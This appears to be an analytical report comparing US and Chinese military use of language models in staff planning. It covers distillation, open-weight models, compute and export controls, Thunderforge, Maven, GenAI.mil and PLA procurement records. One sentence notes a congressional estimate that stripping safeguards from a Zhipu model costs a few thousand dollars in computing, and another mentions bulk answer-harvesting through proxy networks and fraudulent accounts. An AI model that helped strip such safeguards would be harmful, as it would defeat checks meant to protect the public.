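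The unit's researchers wanted a model that could explain military source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, because whoever runs the model can see what users send it. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and designed that model to run entirely within military networks. AsiaOne describes the code GPT-3.5 summarised as sensitive, which is odd given the researchers' warning. Perhaps they sent OpenAI only code they could risk exposing and kept the classified code for the finished Chinese model.

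A military staff could apply the same method to planning by having an American model analyse published orders and historical battles, training a Chinese model on the answers, and then giving the Chinese model secret plans on a closed network. The Chinese model would still learn from those answers only what the American model could produce from public material. If the American model had not been trained on a good plan for crossing the Taiwan Strait, the Chinese model could not learn one from its answers.

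The review is weaker evidence about command support than the number of papers suggests. Two of the other cases are a drone image system from the National University of Defence Technology and a target-recognition model that the Academy of Military Sciences ran in simulated operations at sea. Both teams used distillation to shrink a model to run on small machines, and AsiaOne does not mention an American teacher model in either case. Researchers at the North University of China did use an American model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but for monitoring social media. Cheung thinks military scientists are also trying to copy American models' reasoning for tactical decisions. That would matter more to a headquarters, because its staff need to see why a model recommends one crossing over another.

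The American models in the military examples were also far from the best available. The unit published its paper in 2025 but used GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. The researchers may have chosen that model because summarising code is fairly easy, or because they could not get anything better. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

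### What China denies

Moonshot denies the Trump administration's allegation that it built Kimi K3 through distillation and credits its own innovations. The Chinese government accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argues that American companies have done similar things. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment. Distillation is indeed standard, but the dispute is about taking answers in bulk from companies whose terms restrict using them to build competing models.

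It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* takes the second view, arguing that distillation can improve a model only so far and pointing to original work in Chinese technical papers that American researchers recognise. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

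The second view seems more convincing. A few thousand copied answers can improve a good model, but someone has to build that model first, and a company that only copied would struggle to come within five months of the leader. Large-scale copying could still account for part of the remaining progress. The origin of a model's abilities matters to a PLA staff mainly because it affects future models. If American companies blocked bulk copying, the next Chinese models might improve more slowly, but the PLA would keep the ones it already has.

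### Open-weight models, from Llama to Qwen

Military researchers can avoid most of this trouble by downloading a trained model. Meta's Llama was the most popular choice in 2024. The Academy of Military Sciences built ChatBIT on the 13-billion-parameter version, even though Meta's licence forbade military use. Meta had no practical way to enforce the licence because the model was already on the researchers' machines.

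Cheung describes how Chinese researchers adapted Llama. An important method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. A model consists largely of big grids of numbers. In Llama-13B, a typical grid has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. LoRA can adjust such a grid by training two strips, each 5,120 numbers long and eight wide. Together they contain about 82,000 numbers, 0.3 percent of the original, which is few enough for a university laboratory to train. Researchers also trained models on pairs of better and worse answers to teach them to prefer the better kind, and stored parameters with fewer bits so that the models would fit on smaller machines.

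The results were mixed evidence of military value. ChatBIT beat the similar Vicuna-13B on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that mostly measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference text. These scores mean little for planning, because a plan can closely match the reference wording and still send a battalion to the wrong side of a river. Researchers at the arms company NORINCO explored a use closer to staff work, using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces, which could give a wargame a more inventive enemy. A team at the aircraft maker AVIC had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while other software adjusted them moment by moment, and the combination improved the simulation's score by about 25 to 31 percent.

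The PLA now has less need for Llama because Chinese companies publish strong models. Most Chinese laboratories release their models' weights (their trained parameters), and by March 2026 other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face, according to the USCC. Chinese models handle Chinese better than Llama did, and no American licence applies to them. Their makers' safeguards are also a minor obstacle, since the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing them from the newest Zhipu model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

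On a secret network, a downloaded model has an advantage over a service run by its maker because no outsider can see the queries, raise the price or withdraw access. US forces that buy closed models depend on their suppliers' terms, which have already led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. However, a downloaded model improves only when someone installs and tests a new version, and the user has to supply the chips.

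### How much computing a staff needs

For each token it writes, a language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, and in many large models they are only some of the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, performs about 2 × 100 billion × 10 million = 2×10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations requires about 50 million times as much computing.

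An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips generating text rarely come near that rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If each chip reaches a tenth of that rate, a server with eight H100s would generate the 10 million tokens in about 42 minutes. That is enough text for more than 350 plans of 20,000 words each, far more than any staff could read.

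The sum leaves out several things that real staff work needs, most obviously reading. A model performs roughly the same number of operations for each token it reads as for each token it writes, so ten questions that each come with a million tokens of manuals and reports double the total. A model also compares each token with the ones before it, and in a conventional design, doubling the length of a document roughly quadruples the work of these comparisons. With a million tokens, they can require several times more operations than everything in the original sum. Engineers can reduce the computation by storing and reusing a model's work on documents that have not changed, but intelligence reports change all the time.

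Using agents multiplies the amount of text a model must read, because each agent repeatedly reads the orders and the other agents' output. Large simulations multiply it further. The table gives rough computing requirements for a model with 100 billion active parameters. It assumes that an H100 runs at a tenth of its top speed and leaves out the extra computation needed for long documents.

| Job | Tokens read and written | Operations | H100s needed |
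|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 10 million tokens in an hour | 10 million | 2×10^18 | 6 |
| 100 agents, each handling 100,000 tokens 100 times, in eight hours | 1 billion | 2×10^20 | 70 |
| 1,000 simulated river crossings in eight hours, at 2 million tokens each | 2 billion | 4×10^20 | 140 |
| 100,000 users, each using 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day | 10 billion | 2×10^21 | 700 |
| Training a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days, at 40 percent of top speed | not applicable | 10^26 | 32,000 |

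All four staff jobs need fewer than 760 H100s, the number at which the November rule begins to apply. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for the training run. The threshold was presumably meant to cover the training of large models, and a great deal of ordinary use falls below it.

Secure sites increase the number of chips an army needs. A civilian company can serve all its customers from one data centre and keep its chips busy day and night, but an army has separate networks for different levels of secrecy, and a headquarters that expects to lose its communications in a war needs its own machines. Each site must hold the entire model in memory, including the inactive parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each site needs at least 13 chips, and in practice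 16, in two servers of eight. Thirty headquarters would need 480 chips, or 960 with a backup site for each, even if most of the chips were idle most of the time.

A thousand or so chips would be a small share of China's supply, which may include hundreds of thousands of smuggled ones. If the PLA had to use Chinese chips that each did a third of the work, it would need perhaps 3,000. Smaller models would need fewer chips, and MilChat, with about 7 billion parameters, can run on one, but small models tend to lose track of long tasks sooner.

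### What the controls hinder

Export controls probably do little to stop a PLA staff from using a language model to summarise intelligence, analyse a mission, draft a few courses of action or write orders. Those tasks need a downloaded model and a few servers at each headquarters. If Chinese staffs lack such tools, the cause is more likely to be procurement, data, security rules or commanders' habits than a shortage of chips.

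Wargaming is more vulnerable to a shortage of chips. A staff can test three options against a simulated enemy with modest equipment, but testing thousands of variations overnight takes over a hundred good chips for a single headquarters. In a crisis, several headquarters may want to do that at once, when cyber units need computing power too. American staffs would have an advantage if they had access to the larger American supply of chips and software that could use it.

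The controls hinder training most. A military planning model might improve by fighting simulated battles and learning from the results, much as game-playing programs do. Simulating a million river crossings of the size in the table would take 1,000 H100s about 46 days, and developers would have to repeat the simulations whenever they found a mistake in the simulator. The PLA also depends on Chinese companies to train the general models that its researchers adapt. By making that training slower and more expensive, the controls may help keep the models available to PLA staffs some months behind the best American ones, although smuggling, renting and distillation weaken the effect.

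The strength of the effect will depend on enforcement, which has changed direction twice in 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, considers one scenario in which Washington bargains away its controls in deals with Beijing and another in which it enforces them robustly, and judges a course between the two more likely. Stricter enforcement would also take time to affect military headquarters, because the chips already in China will keep working for years and the PLA can keep using every model that Chinese companies have already published.

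## What US forces have put into use

Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, described his command in February 2025 as "an AI-enabled headquarters now", with a language model helping commanders make decisions. Since then US forces have ordered planning agents, given chat tools to more than a million people and used AI in a war with Iran. The record of US use is much fuller than the Chinese one, but much of it comes from the companies that sell the software or the officials who run it.

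### Thunderforge

In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to speed up planning by the combatant commands. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the software had to summarise large volumes of information, find patterns, draft operations plans and orders, automatically wargame courses of action, and compare their advantages and risks. These tasks cover nearly every step of staff planning for a whole theatre of war.

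On 5 March 2025 DIU gave the prototype contract, named Thunderforge, to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that also supplies training data to AI developers. OODA Loop's *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal* gives the only indication of the contract's value. The Pacific and European commands, where DIU already had staff, were to be the first to use Thunderforge. They would use it to develop campaigns, divide resources across a theatre and assess strategy.

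Scale AI supplies the agents, which run simulated wargames and use them to improve draft plans, as MeriTalk reports from the contract announcement. Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, software that combines data from drones and other sensors. Anduril was also connecting Scale AI's own language model to Lattice's simulation tools, according to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025).

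In an invented example of how such parts could work together, the Pacific headquarters has 40 tanker aircraft to refuel fighters in the north and bombers in the south. A language model reads the maintenance reports and finds that 32 tankers can fly. One agent drafts two options, the first with 20 tankers in the north and 12 in the south, the second with 16 in each. Another agent turns each option into settings for a simulation, such as bases, take-off times and fuel loads. The simulation calculates that the bombers run short of fuel on the fourth day under the first option. The agents revise that option, run it again and write a comparison for the planners.

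In this arrangement, software designed for the arithmetic does it. The riskiest step is turning the plan into settings, because if an agent enters 23 tankers instead of 32, the simulation will model the wrong force, even if its calculations are correct. Scale AI's marketing concentrates on this step. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats the claim that agents take hours to build a simulation scenario that would take specialists weeks to code. A careful staff would use some of the saved time to check the settings.

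The Pacific command planned to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters and subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy. During the first half, in April 2025, the staff used commercially available reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said it was already using a language model to assess courses of action and would add Thunderforge's agents and simulations in the second half. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported this a week before the second half began. The article is good evidence that the command used language models in a major exercise, but it was published too early to show whether the staff used Thunderforge as planned or how it performed.

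By autumn 2026, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* was advertising "real-world results" from both commands and a 36 percent saving in planning time. Newsroom America's summary, which promotes the same publication, describes the technology as deployed. In a set of policy briefs, Scale AI described the Pentagon more modestly as "experimenting with chatbots, testing the capabilities of agents".

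Thunderforge is probably installed at both headquarters, since the advertisement is aimed at combatant command staffs, who could easily check it. It is unclear whether planners rely on it for real plans or mainly use it in exercises. DIU intended to extend it to the other combatant commands if it met expectations, but Scale AI still mentioned only the original two in its autumn 2026 advertising.

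### The Maven Smart System

Working headquarters have made much more documented use of the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, documents and the positions of friendly forces on one map. In 2024 it drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and another program ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them.

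None of those functions needs a language model. Palantir added language models so that users could question the data in ordinary English, analyse documents they upload and build their own assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, said the models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also look for patterns in thousands of detections, which might reveal, for example, that trucks leave the same depot every third night.

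Batir's account is valuable because much of the other information about these functions comes from Palantir. CSIS took its descriptions of the assistants from unpublished company documents. It also cites a 2023 Palantir video in which an assistant proposes courses of action to an officer, but the video showed features that were still planned when Palantir released it.

Maven's most impressive results are in targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of that work came before November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, so the result is weak evidence about language models. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster,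 on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but CSIS cites no test to support those figures. Researchers at CSET see an opportunity for the services to use software to make similar gains in ammunition resupply and in planning daily air sorties, which follows a 72-hour timeline.

Maven has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, which would give about 127,000 by September 2026. A Pentagon official put the total at more than 100,000 that month (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so the company's claim is roughly right. A wider licence for the Marines began on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

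The Pentagon intends to keep using Maven. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management system.

### GenAI.mil and its users

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has many more users than Maven but mostly serves office work. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT and Grok to it, alongside Google's Gemini, for use with sensitive but unclassified information. A person familiar with ChatGPT's uses expects it to help with routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

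Officials have given conflicting user figures for GenAI.mil. *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". That month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) counted more than 1.6 million people who had used the platform at least once. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports two more figures, which James Mazol, a senior research official, gave in September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives another figure from the same week.

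| Date in 2026 | Number of people | What the official said they did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1.5 million | Used AI every day | DefenseScoop |
| June | More than 1.6 million | Had used GenAI.mil | CDAO |
| September | 1.7 million | Had used GenAI.mil | Harper |
| September | About 500,000 | Used generative AI almost every day | Harper |
| September | More than 2 million | Used GenAI.mil within one week | Graham |

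A platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had, so the September figures must measure different things unless one of them is wrong. Michael's figure also looks like a count of everyone who had tried the platform. If 1.5 million people used it daily in June, two-thirds of them had stopped by September. Mazol's estimate of 500,000 regular users, about 17 percent of a workforce of 3 million, is the most informative.

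In December 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, so even half a million regular users is a big gain in access. But GenAI.mil ran on an unclassified network, and combatant commands write their war plans on classified ones. Michael described the typical user as "the average employee" and contrasted that user with "the warfighters in Central Command". An officer who uses Gemini for job descriptions may learn to write clear instructions and spot invented facts, which would help in a planning cell, but the user count does not measure either skill. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users.

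As an example of the benefits, Michael cited an annual report to Congress that he said would take staff 200 hours to write without AI and takes five with it. That could free officers for better work. The time saved would be worth much less if errors in the draft reached Congress, and the Pentagon has not published error rates for the platform.

### Agents for target options

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a project with the Pacific, European and Southern commands. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They do not choose or strike targets on their own. The CDAO describes a wider purpose for the project, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the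 series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

The announcement named Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company that makes software to coordinate agents, as contributors. It did not mention Scale AI, although two of the three commands were also Thunderforge's first users. The Pentagon may still be pursuing Thunderforge, so the Pacific and European staffs may end up with two sets of agents from different suppliers.

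The Pentagon said it had launched Agent Network, but it also promised testing "throughout development and fielding", which suggests that at least some of the tools were unfinished. It gave no exercise results or number of users. The announcement is weaker evidence of fielding than the September count of Maven users.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model will make things up when a task needs more computation than its answer allows, because the model does only a limited amount of computation per token. For example, a staff looking for the best sequence for 20 deliveries has about 2.4×10^18 possibilities. A model that performs 2×10^11 operations per token and writes 1,000 tokens performs 2×10^14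 operations, so it cannot check them all.

But an agent can pass the deliveries to routing software, which does not try every order. Sikka's argument therefore applies more to a model working alone than to an agent with good tools, provided the agent can identify when it needs them.

Offices across the Pentagon are encouraging people to build their own agents, which an intelligence security official there described as a more immediate problem because governing all of them would be nearly impossible. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, and by June the CDAO counted hundreds of thousands. Most probably do harmless office work, but a headquarters needs to know which agent produced a figure in its plan and whether anyone has tested that agent.

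### The war with Iran

The war with Iran, which Washington named Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. The most detailed public account of AI in staff work during the war comes from Transportation Command, or Transcom, which moves troops, cargo and casualties for the other commands. Vincent (2026) interviewed Transcom's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

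Before the war, Transcom's data specialists worked in a separate building and received requests by email. When the fighting began, the command moved them onto the operations floor, where they could see troop movements and Iranian attacks on the same screens as the staff. Officers brought them problems, and the specialists had to build a basic working tool within 24 hours, then improve it based on users' comments. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks and connected them to Maven. Some were still in use in autumn.

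One tool picked out and summarised State Department diplomatic cables that affected transport, such as those about access to foreign bases or limits on flights over other countries. Transcom's political adviser had been facing hundreds of pages of cables, only some of which were relevant. This is a sensible job for a language model. The most serious error would be to miss a relevant cable, because staff who read only the summaries would not notice that a country had closed its airspace until an aircraft needed a new route.

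Another tool reviewed the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo. Each morning the Transcom commander, General Randall Reed, could ask it what had happened in the last 24 hours and, in about 15 seconds, get a summary that included how many movements had been late. Samuelson said four or five people used to spend hours on this. If four people spent three hours each, the tool saved 12 hours of staff work a day, minus the time spent checking it.

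Samuelson runs the programme described here, so the account may leave out tools that failed. Its details are still specific enough to show that a US command used AI for routine command support during a war. They also suggest that the command could do so quickly because Maven already held much of the data and the programmers sat beside the people who needed the tools. But Samuelson's figures measure only how fast the staff produced a summary. To find out whether Reed made better decisions, Transcom would have to compare results such as late deliveries or wasted flights with and without the tools.

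The evidence from combat operations is less detailed. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as would have been possible before it existed. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and targets chosen before the war, so Maven cannot account for all of it. A count of strikes also doesn't show whether they hit the right targets or helped achieve the war's aims. CSIS also cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven during the war, but it doesn't say which staff tasks Claude performed.

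Michael said in June that specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". According to Michael, AI can help decide when to strike a target that someone else has selected, based on the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. That is command support, and it is consistent with heavy use of Maven during the first day. There is much less public evidence that a language model drafted any part of the campaign plan.

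The war still gave American staffs experience they couldn't get from exercises, because they had to keep the tools running with real data, under attack, for commanders who needed answers that morning. US forces have therefore gone further in fielding these tools than the PLA has publicly shown.

### Networks, data and testing

The Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks are cut off from the public internet, so engineers have to install a commercial model inside each protected system. They also have to get approval for it. Mazol said in September that the department would put leading commercial models on these networks and into its most restricted programmes.

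The Pentagon is also short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that "we don't have the capacity" and wanted staff to use smaller models where they were good enough. If the 500,000 regular GenAI.mil users each read and wrote 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day with a model of 100 billion active parameters, that would take about 10^22 operations. About 3,500 H100 chips running at a tenth of their top speed could do that in the eight hours, but the Pentagon would need more chips for busy times or if the users worked with agents. It has asked for close to $30 billion in 2027 for supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them.

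Scattered data is an older problem. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that before such software, analysts spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the wider effort to connect the services' command systems suffered from duplicated work and restrictive data rules and had no framework to guide it.

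Classification rules add to the difficulty, because a model cannot use a report that its network is not allowed to hold. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reported in October that a Pentagon memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. The department is now trying AI as a remedy, but wrongly marking a secret document as releasable may do more harm than the delay the AI was meant to avoid.

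Testing is harder to judge from outside. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining influence over the testing and oversight of technology in which they have a financial stake. The concern seems reasonable for planning software, because a supplier can report the time saved and leave out the time officers spend correcting the plan. The department had to change the model in 2026, and independent testers would have to repeat their work after each such change.

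### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026, Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

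Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept the new terms within three days. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, by 2 September. President Trump had separately told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

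The Pentagon holds that the law, not a supplier's terms, should limit what US forces do with a model. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A commander has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a planning tool during an operation. Anthropic says the government is punishing it for refusing to drop its two prohibitions.

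Neither prohibition would stop a staff from summarising cables, comparing courses of action or writing orders. The dispute still affects command support because the Pentagon ordered Claude removed for every purpose, including those the two sides agreed on.

The courts have disagreed because Anthropic challenged two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The vote was two to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

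On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It argues that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

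Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Grok, have agreed to provide models for classified networks. When CSIS wrote its account, it was unclear which of them would replace Claude in Maven. Palantir says its software works with many models, but a staff that switched would still have to retest its assistants, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions or make different mistakes. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would not happen again. Having several approved models on each network would protect headquarters if the Pentagon broke with another supplier, but it would require testing every planning tool with each model.

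## What procurement records and company claims show of Chinese systems

PLA units have published many requests for language models, and a few concern command directly. But there seems to be no public record of a Chinese headquarters using one every day, and there seem to be no public user figures like the Pentagon's counts of 100,000 Maven users and half a million regular GenAI.mil users. Most of what outsiders know comes from procurement notices, which show what the PLA wanted to buy, and from companies trying to sell these systems.

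### Nine thousand requests

*China's Military AI Wish List*, which CSET published in February 2026, is the largest study of these notices. Its three researchers gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, largely to attract companies that had not worked with it before. They used keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to pick these requests out of a larger collection, then used the model to translate them into English. The researchers read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese text for requests about command, intelligence and targeting.

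The total is a poor measure of demand for language models because "AI-related" also covered robots, virtual reality and data storage systems. The researchers did not count requests by technique or task because many were vague or involved several at once. The study therefore does not show how many units asked for a language model, let alone one that drafts plans.

Many of the decision-support requests were for systems that would collect news, social media and business data and predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters. One unit wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech and text. At least one request came close to staff planning. It was for a tool to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" when major events occur at home or abroad. Other requests were for systems to control forces, including one to direct more than 80 aircraft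 at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of CSET's examples is a request for a tool to draft and wargame whole operations plans, as the Pentagon's request for Thunderforge was. The PLA may not want such a tool yet, or it may request one only in secret.

The budgets in the procurement records were mostly small, and the PLA often wanted delivery within three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign of experimentation, which seems right. A company can build a prototype in six months but would struggle to connect a planning tool to a theater command's secret data in that time.

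CSET had no access to classified purchases and could not tell whether any bidder delivered something that worked. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

### Requests for DeepSeek and Qwen

CSET's collection ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in purchasing documents from the PLA and the defence industry by late May 2025. Most dated from March onward, and some documents contained more than one reference. But Haver found only three likely purchases of generative AI for intelligence work, and another 15 that were plausible but too vaguely described to confirm. One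 of the three was a system to spot outbreaks of infectious disease.

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's purchasing site carries about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 such documents would be one in 50,000. Most of the other notices presumably concern ordinary goods and services, so this ratio reflects DeepSeek's share of all PLA purchasing, not its share of the PLA's AI work. Some of the requests led to contracts, most of which went to private companies.

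Two of the CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, have since described later requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, much of which an intelligence section does every day. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but the evidence better fits their caveat that the documents cannot support comprehensive claims about its adoption of military AI.

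The request most relevant to command dates from January 2026. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers the records in the House committees' joint report, the military sought servers to support an "intelligent command information system". Developers had to be able to work on it with both DeepSeek and Qwen, which suggests that the servers were for building and adapting software before any staff officer used it. IANS does not name the unit or say how many servers it wanted, so the scale is unclear from its report. Two servers might equip one headquarters, while a hundred might equip a whole theater command.

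Other notices suggest the PLA's plans are becoming more ambitious. In October 2024 it wanted Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. By May 2026 it was inviting comments on a project in which four families of Chinese models would write software and build agents on a network with no internet connection. That project was still under consultation, whereas Pentagon staff already build agents on GenAI.mil.

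Counting notices can also overstate the number of systems. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 request for a cyber training system with DeepSeek that could perform "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS quotes the same two phrases from a 10 July notice for a military cyber range. The second notice may be for a different project that borrowed the wording, or the PLA may have had to advertise the first project again.

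A procurement notice that names DeepSeek shows that a PLA unit wants the model. It doesn't show that the unit uses it or that DeepSeek supplied it, since the company's models are open-weight and a contractor can install them without its help. Cheung and Lau, who found the records, call adoption "nascent". In a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) read more into the records than they contain, citing them as confirmation of DeepSeek's "true nature".

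### DataExa's eight seconds

Companies claim much more than the purchasing records show. DataExa, a software company in Xiamen, launched a model called Tianji in 2023 and describes it as China's first military large model. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a newsletter article that draws heavily on the company's material, repeats its claims that a theater command uses the model to plan ammunition transport and that a joint operations command centre has used it to cut the sequence of threat assessment, target allocation and damage assessment to eight seconds. If these claims are accurate, at least one Chinese headquarters uses a language model for some of its most demanding work.

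The technical description is plausible. The largest version has about 130 billion parameters and apparently needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 260 of the chips' combined 384 gigabytes. DataExa also had good models to start from. Haver found that its development platform included Meta's Llama and ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

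The eight-second figure is much harder to believe. Damage assessment comes after a strike, and a missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers only about eight kilometres in eight seconds. The figure presumably describes a simulation, a prediction of damage, or computing time excluding the missile's flight.

To believe the claim, an outsider would need to know what the eight seconds covered and how long the same work took before. Eight seconds would be a far more impressive improvement on ten minutes than on 12 seconds. The number of targets also matters, because assigning 500 missiles to 200 ships is much harder than assigning five to three. The state of the data matters too. For the US trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the vendor had cleaned the data in advance.

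It is also unclear how much of the work the language model did. At 40 tokens a second, a model would write about 240 words in eight seconds. Conventional software can match weapons to targets, and the language model may only have summarised the result. Above all, judging the system's accuracy would require comparing its allocations and damage estimates with correct answers. No officer could properly review three linked judgements in eight seconds, so either the eight seconds did not include human approval or nobody checked the output.

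DataExa's customer list includes most of the PLA's services and several organs of the Central Military Commission, but it is inconclusive. It still includes the Strategic Support Force, which China dissolved in 2024. The company has also operated since 2014 and sells other software, so a customer on the list may never have bought Tianji. The newsletter found one purchasing document, for a training platform that uses a large model. The buyer was in Changsha and may have been the National University of Defense Technology, and a university's training platform is weak evidence for a claim about a joint command centre.

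Haver warns that companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. American claims can be just as vague. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as writing that AI turns work that took hours or days into seconds. His claim is no better measured than DataExa's figure, but he runs the headquarters it describes, and Congress can question him about it.

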